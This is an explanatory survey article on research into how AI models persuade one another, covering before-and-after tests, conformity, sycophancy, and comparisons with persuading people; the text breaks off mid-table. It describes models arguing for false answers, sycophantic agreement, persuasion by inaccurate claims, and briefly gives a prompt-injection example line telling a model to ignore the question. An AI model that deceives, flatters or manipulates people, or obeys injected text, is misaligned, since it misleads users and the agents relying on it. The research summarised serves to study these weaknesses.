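# How AI models persuade other AI models, and how false beliefs spread between them

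## What it means for one model to persuade another

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A growing share of the models' input comes from other models. In a multi-agent pipeline, one model's output becomes input for others. For example, one model writes code and a second reviews it, or several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and answer again. Research on persuasion between models studies how such messages change the receiving model's answers.

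The persuader is the model or person that argues that another model should change its answer or stance. The target model receives the message (papers also call it the persuadee, the listener or the receiver).

A model answers factual questions using both its parameters, the billions of numbers in which training stores knowledge, and its context. The context is all the text the model is given when it answers: the question, the conversation so far, any documents, and any messages from other models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses the term "in-context updating" for cases where the context changes the answer a model would otherwise give. Users usually want this to happen. For example, training can't supply yesterday's football results, so the model has to take them from a news page. But a false sentence or a bad argument from another model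 can change the answer in the same way.

Whether a model follows a claim in its context depends heavily on how certain the wording is. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, put false claims about colours into the context and then asked, for example, what colour grass is. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, followed the context on 90% of prompts that stated the claim as definite ("The grass is definitely purple") and on 14% of prompts that called it an unverified rumour.

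How a question is set up also affects how often a model repeats a false claim. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. With one contradicting sentence placed before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time. When the sentence was instead presented as a new source after the model had already answered, the rate was 85.1%, and well-known facts held up better than obscure ones. Instructing the models to answer from their own knowledge lowered the rate much further, to between 6% and 71% depending on the model. That drop is a reason for caution in calling this persuasion. When a prompt supplies a document and then a question, the task is normally to use the document, so a high rate of following it is weak evidence that the document convinced the model.

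### Persuasion and its neighbours

Definitions of persuasion differ between papers. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define it as influence that works through the target's own decision-making and that the target could in principle resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which uses open reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses. They define deception as manipulation that induces false beliefs. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instead treat persuasion, deception and coercion as separate, with coercion meaning threats and penalties. The difference affects how to interpret experimental results, because a persuader who argues for a wrong answer nearly always has to assert something false. Most experiments on factual questions therefore count as persuasion under Jones and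 Bergen's definition but come close to deception under Smith and colleagues'.

A model's answer can change in different ways. For example, suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra. A message then leads it to answer Sydney.

In persuasion by argument, a peer points out that Sydney is Australia's largest and oldest city and argues that the government would therefore be based there. The facts are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In deception, the peer falsely claims to have looked up the constitution and found Sydney named as the capital.

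Conformity means adopting the answer that peers assert, whether or not they give reasons. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses the purest test, in which peers give no reasons. Each model sees seven earlier participants give the same wrong letter, such as "C", and must reply with only a letter. The human comparison comes from a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which participants went along with the group on about 32% of the trials where it unanimously gave a wrong answer.

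Sycophancy means giving way to a user to agree or please, rather than because of evidence. For example, a user writes "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" and the model agrees. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary updating, since a user's opinion is also weak evidence. Shapira and colleagues tried to separate the two by telling four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim moved the answers by a similar amount in both cases. They conclude that factual sycophancy is largely updating that gives the user's word too much weight. The result is evidence against the explanation that models flatter only when the user will see the answer. It is weaker evidence against the older explanation, that training rewarded agreement, because a habit formed that way could persist with no user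 present.

Finally, a model may obey an instruction that someone has inserted into the text it reads. For example, a web page contains the line "Ignore the question and answer Sydney", and the model answers Sydney, though the page gives no argument for that answer. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

A model's changed answer looks the same whatever caused the change, so experimenters can only tell the causes apart by varying the message. They remove the reasons, attribute the claim to someone else, or change who will read the reply.

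### Why researchers speak of stated beliefs

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs that persuasion could change. As Jones and Bergen describe the dispute, some hold that the models have the right sort of causal and historical connection to the world to have beliefs about it, while others hold that they learn only patterns in the form of language. Researchers can count changed answers without settling this dispute. A stated belief is the answer or stance that a model gives when asked, with no assumption about what it holds internally. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) use the phrase in the title of *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*.

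There are also practical reasons for the modest wording. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) cites several studies in which the attitudes that models express are unstable and depend on the wording of the prompt. Beliefs are also normally connected to one another. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), a belief is central to the extent that other things depend on it. Someone who stopped believing the Earth is round would have to rethink navigation, time zones and astronomy. A model might well answer "flat" at the end of a long conversation and then work out a flight path over a globe, and an experiment that records one answer would miss the inconsistency. Whether anything changes inside the model is a separate question that requires internal measurements.

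### The before-and-after test

Most experiments on factual questions share one design:

1. Ask the target model the question alone.
2. Keep only the questions that it answers correctly.
3. Show it a message that argues for one particular wrong answer, the target answer.
4. Ask the question again.

The pattern goes back to *The Earth is Flat because…* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). They took 1,500 easy questions from existing collections and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write misinformation for each. One question asks who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The answer is Jonah, but GPT-4 argued for Noah. In a "logical" message, it claimed that the only whale able to swallow a man was extinct by Jonah's time; in others, it invoked a lifetime of studying ancient languages or appealed to the reader's feelings. After conversations of up to four turns, ChatGPT had switched to a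 wrong answer on 50.1% of the questions it had first got right, GPT-4 on 20.7%, and the small open model Llama-2-7B on 78.2%. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024.

Xu and colleagues measured persuasion by asking the model the multiple-choice question separately after each turn, rather than by its replies to the persuader, and they kept that exchange out of the conversation history. In between a quarter and nearly half of ChatGPT's conversations, depending on the question set, the model at some point voiced agreement with the false claim but still picked the right answer in the separate check. Xu and colleagues use the word sycophancy only for this behavior, whereas for Shapira and colleagues a sycophantic model has changed its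 answer. The design was limited in that GPT-4 wrote the persuader's messages in advance, so the persuader never responded to the target model's objections.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, give the usual measures. Let N be the number of questions kept in step 2. Then:

- persuasion rate = (questions on which the model now gives the target answer) / N
- remain rate = (questions on which it keeps its original answer) / N
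- other rate = 1 − persuasion rate − remain rate

The other rate covers third answers, refusals and invalid replies. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly on its own, then reads an argument for a wrong answer to each of those 700.

| Second answer | Questions | Share of the 700 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target answer | 210 | 30% (persuasion rate) |
| The original, correct answer | 455 | 65% (remain rate) |
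| Something else | 35 | 5% (other rate) |

If the answers to the remaining 300 questions stay wrong, accuracy over the whole set falls from 70% to 45.5%, a drop of 24.5 percentage points (pp).

Papers divide by different numbers. Huang and colleagues, who repeated the method of Xu and colleagues on newer models, divide by all the questions, which would turn the 30% here into 21%. This can make a model seem harder to persuade just because it knew less to begin with. Xu and colleagues divide by the 700 but count every wrong answer, including third answers, as a success for the persuader. With 35 third answers, their figure would be 35%.

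Lucky guesses cause a subtler problem. On four-option questions, a model that knows 600 answers and guesses at the other 400 will also score about 700. About 100 of its 700 "correct beliefs" are then guesses, which the model is easily persuaded to change. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, estimate that guesses make up roughly 12% of correct answers on MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and up to 57% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

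Answers can also shift for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as the order of the options. Zhao and colleagues always put the correct answer at A and the target at D. When they swapped the positions, the pattern across models stayed the same but the rates changed. Differences between models under one set-up are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. A comparison run without the persuasive message also helps, and Smith and colleagues build their experiments around one.

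### When changing the answer is right

A model that never changed its answer would score a perfect remain rate, but it would be useless in a group whose members are there to catch each other's errors. If every message in the test is wrong, a model with good judgement gets the same score as a stubborn one.

The remedy is to test persuasion in both directions. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) distinguishes negative persuasion, towards a wrong answer, from positive persuasion, towards a right one. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues) likewise tests models with both misleading and corrective messages. Resistance is the rate at which a model keeps a correct answer when others argue for or assert a wrong one. In the example, it is 65%. Receptivity is the rate at which a model gives up a wrong answer when others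 argue for or assert the correct one. If peers argued for the right answer on the other 300 questions and the model accepted it on 150, receptivity would be 50% and final accuracy would be 60.5% instead of 45.5%.

The second direction can change how we judge a model. Shapira and colleagues found that when a user suggested an answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus 5 look much better. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy and was correct on half of the questions, the rates were 27% and 98%.

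Measuring changes in both directions does not settle what a model ought to do. Suppose a model has good grounds for giving the first of two options a probability of 70%, and a source that is right nine times in ten names the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, lowers the first option's probability to (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%. The model should switch, but if the first option happens to be true, the before-and-after test would record the switch as a failure. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time and not by whether it turns out correct, and *BASIL* (2025) measures how far models depart from Bayesian updating. This standard is hard to apply to peers because most experiments don't give the target model their track record, so nobody can say exactly how far it should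 move.

### Facts and opinions

A question such as whether cities should ban cars has no correct answer, so there are no "correct" cases to keep and a changed stance is not in itself an error. Persuasion therefore has to be measured as movement from the starting point. Zhao and colleagues sort stances into support, neutral and oppose, and count a shift of one step towards the persuader's target. Because this misses smaller movements, they also use a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support) and divide the shift by the largest shift possible in that direction. If the target is 5, a model that moves from 2 to 4 has covered two of three possible points and scores 0.67. A model that moves from 2 to 1 has gone as far as it can away from the target and scores −1.

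A 30% persuasion rate on facts and a score of 0.30 on opinions are therefore different quantities, and even the ranking of models depends on the task. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests of persuasiveness and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave repeatable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This is partly because some models refuse some tasks, and a model that declines to play a con artist scores zero even if it could have argued well. A persuasion score therefore reflects both ability and willingness, and is a poor guide to how the model would do on a different task.

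Three questions matter most to anyone who builds systems in which models read each other's output. How well do such arguments persuade models compared with people, and do the same features of a message work on both? When a false claim enters a group or chain of agents, does it disappear, or does it keep replacing correct stated beliefs with false ones (belief corruption)? And are the models that persuade best also the easiest to persuade?

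## Experiments in which one model argues with another

The most direct test of persuasion between models is to instruct one to persuade another. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuade Me if You Can* with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The target model first gives its view of a claim and a score from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader, instructed to win complete support and not to switch sides, responds with an argument. In the short version, the target then gives its final decision. In the long version, the target replies with a new score and the persuader responds again, until the target reaches 5 or the persuader has made four arguments. The conversation ends with a prompt for a final score.

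The result is the change from the first score to the last, on the same −1 to 1 scale that Zhao and colleagues use for opinions. For each target and claim, every persuader started from the same opening statement, so differences between persuaders don't come from different openings.

One set of 961 claims covered matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be free to sell lab-grown meat. The other 817 claims came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. For the TruthfulQA claims, the persuader had to argue for a wrong answer, for example that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach.

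The main experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, several generations behind those of late 2026. Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both were roughly 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Target models changed their positions more when they received more arguments, but for most persuaders the first two arguments had the largest effect. Most persuaders were also more effective when they agreed with the claim.

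The models' ranking as persuaders stayed much the same across settings, but their ranking as targets changed. On misinformation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were over 50% more resistant than the next most resistant model. On opinions, GPT-4o was comparatively hard to persuade with one argument, but four arguments persuaded it more than they did GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.3-70B was the easiest to persuade with one argument, and Claude 3 Haiku was the easiest with four. A model's resistance to a single message is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance over a conversation, which in some other experiments lasts 25 or 30 turns.

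### When the persuader gives way

In one of the published conversations, Claude 3 Haiku had to convince Llama-3.3-70B that a watched pot never boils. Llama objected that watching has no physical effect on the water. Haiku switched to the weaker claim that waiting makes time seem slower, then conceded that the original statement was wrong. Llama accepted the revised claim and reported a score of 4, then 5. When the final prompt restated the original claim, Llama scored it 1.

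Judged only by the scores during the conversation, Haiku would have been completely successful, but Haiku was the one that had changed position. On misinformation, the average score dropped at the final step for every persuader, which Bozdag and colleagues attribute to the same kind of drift. The final score reveals the problem in this example, but not always. In another conversation, a target declared complete support for the watermelon claim and explained that it meant the claim as a humorous teaching aid.

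They therefore checked the scores in several ways. Human annotators read 125 conversations and judged whether the target agreed, disagreed or was neutral, and their judgement matched the target's own report 76% of the time. In a second check, on the false claims, the target picked an answer from a list after the conversation. Depending on the model, the target both declared support for the false answer and picked it in 64% to 78% of cases. These figures make sense only as shares of the conversations that ended in declared support, because the highest belongs to GPT-4o-mini, one of the two hardest models to move on misinformation. On that reading, in 22% to 36% of the conversations where the target declared support for a false answer, it did not pick that answer from the list.

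The starting scores can be noisy too. The researchers asked the targets for their view of the same opinion claims five times. For four of the models, the starting score used in the experiment matched the most common answer in 57% to 75% of cases. For Llama-3.1-8B it matched in 16%, so some of the change in that model's scores is probably variation from one run to the next.

### One exchange with a dissenter

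Models in a pipeline usually do their own work and pass it on without being told to persuade each other, but sometimes they disagree. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation. Two models independently put the same text into one of two categories and explained their choice. Where they disagreed, one of them saw both answers and explanations and decided again. The other model had written its explanation without knowing that it would have to convince anyone.

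The experiment used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two sizes each of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In three tasks covering about 239,000 texts in total, the models classified statements as positive or negative, answered yes-or-no commonsense questions, and judged whether remarks were sarcastic.

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers repeated each step ten times and measured the change in probability:

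influence = (share of runs that give the peer's answer after the exchange) − (share that gave it before)

Suppose a model working alone calls a remark literal in all ten runs, but calls it sarcastic in eight of ten after reading a peer's argument for sarcasm. The peer's influence on that item is 0.8. If a model moves away from the peer's answer, the change is negative, and the researchers count it separately as backfire.

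Among the largest models of each family, influence was above 0.5 for most pairs and often above 0.75. The score gives equal weight to every combination of starting answers, including rare ones in which a model wavered between runs, so it isn't the share of real disagreements in which a model would switch. Still, a peer's explanation was often enough to overturn a model's judgement, even though the peer wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

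Laustsen and colleagues' main finding is that the result of a disagreement depended more on which model was listening than on which was speaking. They averaged the influence each model received and exerted on each task. The averages for influence received varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.19, against 0.10 for influence exerted. Gemma-27B was swayed by almost any other model, and its averages for influence received ranged from 0.78 to 0.89 across the tasks. On sarcasm, gpt-oss-20b's average was only 0.28, although it was a strong persuader itself.

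The comparison covers only four models, so the gap could be smaller with other speakers. The gap does fit the pattern in the conversations of Bozdag and colleagues, where the ranking of persuaders stayed the same while the ranking of targets changed. For a developer, this implies that the model that reads the messages and makes the decision deserves at least as much testing as the models that write to it.

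Models that were more certain, meaning that they gave the same answer more often across repeated runs, were generally easier to influence. The rank correlation across models and tasks was 0.61, though over only about a dozen data points. Gemma-27B gave the same label in all ten runs on about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the easiest model to influence. Most of the models gave the great majority of these texts the same label, although the true labels were split about evenly. A model can consistently favour one label without having a reason for it that would stand up to an argument.

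Larger models looked more persuasive at first, but the advantage came mostly from pairs in which a model faced a copy of itself. When the two sizes of Gemma or of Llama faced each other, the smaller model was at least as influential as the larger one, though the small Qwen was not very effective against the large Qwen. Small peers also caused more backfire, perhaps because the larger model took a weak explanation as confirmation that it had been right.

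Follow-up tests on the sarcasm task show what a listening model relies on. In the main experiment, Qwen-72B barely moved towards Llama-70B's answers (an influence of 0.13). Llama's influence rose to 0.76 when Qwen's own earlier answer was removed from the prompt, and to 0.53 when both explanations were removed, leaving only two labels. Qwen's influence on Llama changed much less. It was 0.53 in the main experiment, 0.53 without Llama's own earlier answer and 0.45 without explanations. Most of the effect on Llama therefore didn't need an argument. That is closer to conformity, or to treating a request to reconsider as a hint that it was wrong, than to persuasion.

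But a better explanation can persuade a model regardless of who appears to have written it. When the researchers swapped the labels and explanations between Llama-70B and gpt-oss-20b, so that each model saw its own case presented as the peer's, both gave more weight to the case that gpt-oss had written.

Giving way sometimes helped. The second round improved performance most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally reduced it on the easier task of judging sentiment. An easily persuaded model benefits when its first answer was little more than a default response, but does worse if that answer was right.

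### Which messages work, and how soon

If so much depends on the listener, a tactic that works on one model may well fail on another. Huang and colleagues tested this with a scheme from communication research that divides persuasion into source, message, channel and receiver. Their 1,236 yes-or-no questions covered general facts, medical research and whether a post was hateful. GPT-4o wrote up to four rounds of argument for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. On top of these appeals, the researchers varied one element at a time:

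- **Source:** a note presented the speaker as a supervisor or as a member of the model's own group.
- **Message:** GPT-4o rewrote the argument more politely or added statistics.
- **Receiver:** the target's own instructions gave it, for example, low self-esteem or little confirmation bias.

One model tried to persuade the other through a multi-turn conversation. After each round, the researchers recorded the target model's stated belief with a separate yes-or-no question, as Xu and colleagues did. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the arguments did not change a correct answer to a wrong one, before the researchers added the extra tactics.

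| Target model | General facts | Medical research | Hateful posts | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Model size again predicts the scores poorly. The 7B version of Qwen has a better average than the version ten times its size, and Huang and colleagues suggest that more extensive alignment training may make larger models more agreeable. The average is limited evidence, though, because the two models are nearly level on general facts. The gap comes from the other two sets, and whether a post is hateful is partly a matter of judgement. The scores are also shares of all the questions, which makes models that know less look better.

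No tactic worked on every model. Instructions telling GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem lowered its score by 19 percentage points on average, the most consistent effect in the study, but an outside persuader can't normally rewrite the target's instructions. Presenting the speaker as a supervisor lowered Llama-70B's score on general facts from 45.3% to 31.6% and raised Mistral's from 8.9% to 27.4%. Politeness made Llama-3B harder to mislead, raising its score from 4.3% to 23.5%, possibly because polite rewriting softened the false claim. That would fit Shih and colleagues' finding that models follow definite statements far more than hedged ones.

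In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similarly mixed results using 1,919 false facts and eleven tactics from psychology. Each of four models wrote a message and then tried it on a copy of itself. Presenting information as scarce raised the persuasion rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 29% to 42% but had little effect on the others. Repetition raised Qwen-7B's rate from 44% to 55% and lowered Llama's slightly. Fluency (making a claim easy to take in) raised the rate for all four models, while flattery lowered it for all four. Without instructions to use a particular tactic, the persuaders mostly used the same few. Persuasion also succeeded less often when the researchers paraphrased the question, so some targets had learned little more than an answer to one wording.

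The models also differed in how soon they changed their answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, 82.5% of Llama-3B's changes came after the first message. The average turn of change was between 1.1 and 1.4 for Llama-3B, depending on the questions, and between 3.2 and 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini. The average can exceed four, the number of rounds, because cases in which the model never changed its answer count as 6. It therefore reflects both how often a model changed its answer and how quickly.

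The researchers hoped that asking a model to state its confidence, from 0 to 5, would make it hold to its answers more firmly, as repeatedly expressing an attitude can do for people. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, it lowered resistance instead. Asking for confidence cut Qwen-7B's score on hateful posts from 61.1% to 4.9%, but raised Mistral's on medical questions from 4.7% to 28.1%. It hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's score on general facts under the plain arguments, but lowered it from 85.3% to 36.1% when the model's instructions also mentioned confirmation bias. Nobody knows why, but stating a number may bring out doubts that would otherwise have had no effect, or the extra task may interfere with answering. Stated confidence did tend to fall over several rounds before an answer changed, so it might serve as a warning sign even though asking for it can lower resistance.

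A model's change of answer may also be temporary. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) measured whether models kept a new stance after eight unrelated interactions. For the GPT and Mistral models in the test, appeals to authority and to evidence produced the most lasting changes. The Llama model had its highest rate of lasting change when the persuader used no tactic at all, which is a good reason to always include a no-tactic condition for comparison.

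### Strengthening a view and planting a new one

All these experiments push a model away from its first answer. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, compared that with pushing a model further in the direction it already leans. They used Llama-3.1-8B as both the persuader and the target. The target played one of 3,309 characters based on real respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, with details such as their age, job, religion and politics. The persuader first chatted with the target until it found a belief that mattered to the character, such as "Retirement enhances quality of life." The target also picked the belief its character cared about least from a list of ten, which included the view that tea is more relaxing than coffee.

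The persuader then spent 30 turns trying to make the target more extreme about one of the two beliefs. In control conversations it discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, a questionnaire outside the conversation asked how important the belief was, how the target felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war. The comparison subtracts each control first:

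difference = (reinforcing − its control) − (planting − its control)

Both approaches made the answers more extreme, and reinforcing an existing belief had the larger effect on all six measures. The effect spread to a related belief that the target had named earlier, while the unimportant belief stayed comparatively stable. None of the eight tactics was consistently the best. Repeating the experiment with Qwen3-8B, without the specific tactics, gave the same overall pattern.

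It is less clear that these results show radicalization. The persuader's instructions said that it would spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief, while in the control conversations both figures were zero. The questionnaire asked the target for the same quantities, so a target that repeated numbers from the conversation would look radicalized. Repetition can't explain why reinforcing a belief worked better than planting one, since both used the same instructions, but the choice of topics might. A character could plausibly care a great deal about retirement or family hardship, whereas a model playing a secretary from a large city would be out of character if it said it would go to war over tea.

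The role-play also broke down at times. By the end of the conversations, 6% to 8% of replies said that the target was an AI without feelings, time or money. Seckin and colleagues removed the replies that mentioned being an AI and found the same pattern. Rewording the question about war, however, changed the results. Though they say that AI agents are not models of humans, they worry that an agent set up to mirror its user's opinions might be easiest to manipulate through those opinions. The results make that plausible for small models playing characters, but none of the agents in the experiment could spend a real user's money.

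### Limits of two-model experiments

Most persuaders in this work argue because they are prompted to, so the results show what happens when a model tries to persuade but give little evidence of how often it would try unasked. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. Dementaviciute and colleagues, whose comparison included versions of the tests by Bozdag's and Ju's groups, found that models refused mostly on manipulative tasks and that refusals lowered the agreement between rankings by about a quarter. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to win arguments, so results from prompted persuaders don't set an upper limit on how persuasive a model can be.

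The targets have no search engine, no documents and no way to run a calculation, so a model that reads an invented study can only judge whether it sounds right. An agent that could look the study up might do much better. Some targets also have no memory of the conversation. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, wiped the target's memory after each attempt, on the theory that models often keep refusing merely to stay consistent with earlier refusals. DeepSeek-Chat gave the false answer at least once in eight attempts on 90% to 96% of 50 facts. These figures don't establish the theory, because eight fresh attempts would raise the rate for almost any model and there was no matching run with memory. The jump in Qwen-72B's score when it could no longer see its own earlier answer is better evidence, though Llama-70B showed no such jump.

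The answer format also affects the results. When a model must choose between two options, a small loss of confidence can make it switch, which looks like a full change of belief. A model answering in free text can give the requested answer without endorsing it. Cai had a second model classify the successful attempts, and it labeled 15% to 21% of them as compliance, for instance because the target had framed its answer as part of a hypothetical scenario.

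Nearly all of these targets also hear from only one other party. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models as legal decision tools, notes that earlier work typically left out three-party situations. A judge hears both sides, and a model that is persuaded by any single argument might still choose well between two opposing ones. Tests with one persuader can't distinguish such a model from one that agrees with whatever it read last.

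## The effect on people compared with the effect on models

The evidence doesn't show whether people or models are generally easier to persuade with arguments written by AI. A short conversation with a persuasive model can make either of them give up a correct answer, and the rates at which they do so overlap widely. There is somewhat better evidence that people and models respond to partly different features of a message.

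### Why the usual figures don't compare

The usual measures of persuasion in people and in models can't be converted into each other. Studies of people mostly use contested issues, such as a government policy, and report how far the average answer moved along a scale. Studies of models mostly use questions with right answers and report what share of the correct answers became wrong.

Suppose ten people rate a policy from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. They then read an argument for the policy.

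| What happened | Average shift | New supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten moved from 30 to 40 | 10 points | 0 |
| One moved from 0 to 100, nine stayed where they were | 10 points | 1 |
| All ten moved from 45 to 55 | 10 points | 10 |

A typical study of people would report a 10-point effect in all three cases. The before-and-after test that researchers use on models would give persuasion rates of 0%, 10% and 100%. But under that test, a tiny loss of confidence can count as a full reversal.

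*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the effect of one conversation both as movement on a scale and as a change in votes. A chatbot argued openly with people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved the average view by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12% of the scale's length. When the researchers treated one of the questions, on paying everyone $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The ratio between the two figures depends on how many people start close to the line between yes and no, so it can't be used to convert the results of other studies.

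### How far AI moves people's opinions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

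The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders had a smaller effect.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
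| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

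The AI was probably more persuasive than the debaters because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. These limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The experiment shows that length or speed matters, but the evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker because it is a correlation across 13 averages.

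The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number did, and how strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate. Similarly, padding an argument can make it more persuasive to models.

If people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, arguing for the truth may give a persuader little advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief in the theory on a scale from 0 to 100 rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for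 it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it.

The averages are close, but large changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. Of these, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a conspiracy theory mostly made people think it might be true, while arguing against it led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

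The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, did about as well in both directions. But when it was told to use only accurate arguments, its case for the conspiracy raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its case against lowered it by 11.0. So the truth had an advantage when the persuader wasn't allowed to invent evidence. People also gave up their new beliefs readily. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims left belief about 6 points below where it had started.

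### People steered on questions with right answers

Experiments in which people answer factual questions allow a fairer comparison with the experiments on models. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz with two options per question and paid them for correct answers. For each question, a chat partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned money for persuading the quiz taker.

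People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had a smaller effect in both directions (78.0% and 62.4%).

These figures allow a rough estimate of the persuasion rate. If arguing for a wrong answer never accidentally led anyone to the right one, Claude turned about 22% of correct answers into wrong ones (15.1 of every 70.2), and human persuaders turned 11%. The estimate is rough because the people with a partner didn't first answer alone, so the baseline comes from a different group. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was persuaded almost as often (20.7%) as people were by Claude, but the similarity is largely a coincidence because GPT-4 faced easy questions, while the people's quiz mixed trivia with trick questions and forecasts.

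*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to the before-and-after test. People answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer.

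The third experiment had 420 participants. The last question was always the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. On the four earlier questions, the adviser had been right every time for some participants and wrong every time for others. Half of the participants had learned the correct answer after each of those questions. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a message that called the wrong answer correct. The table shows the share of participants who gave up their correct answer.

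| Adviser's record on earlier questions | Conversation | Bare hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right, and the person knew | 67% | 25% |
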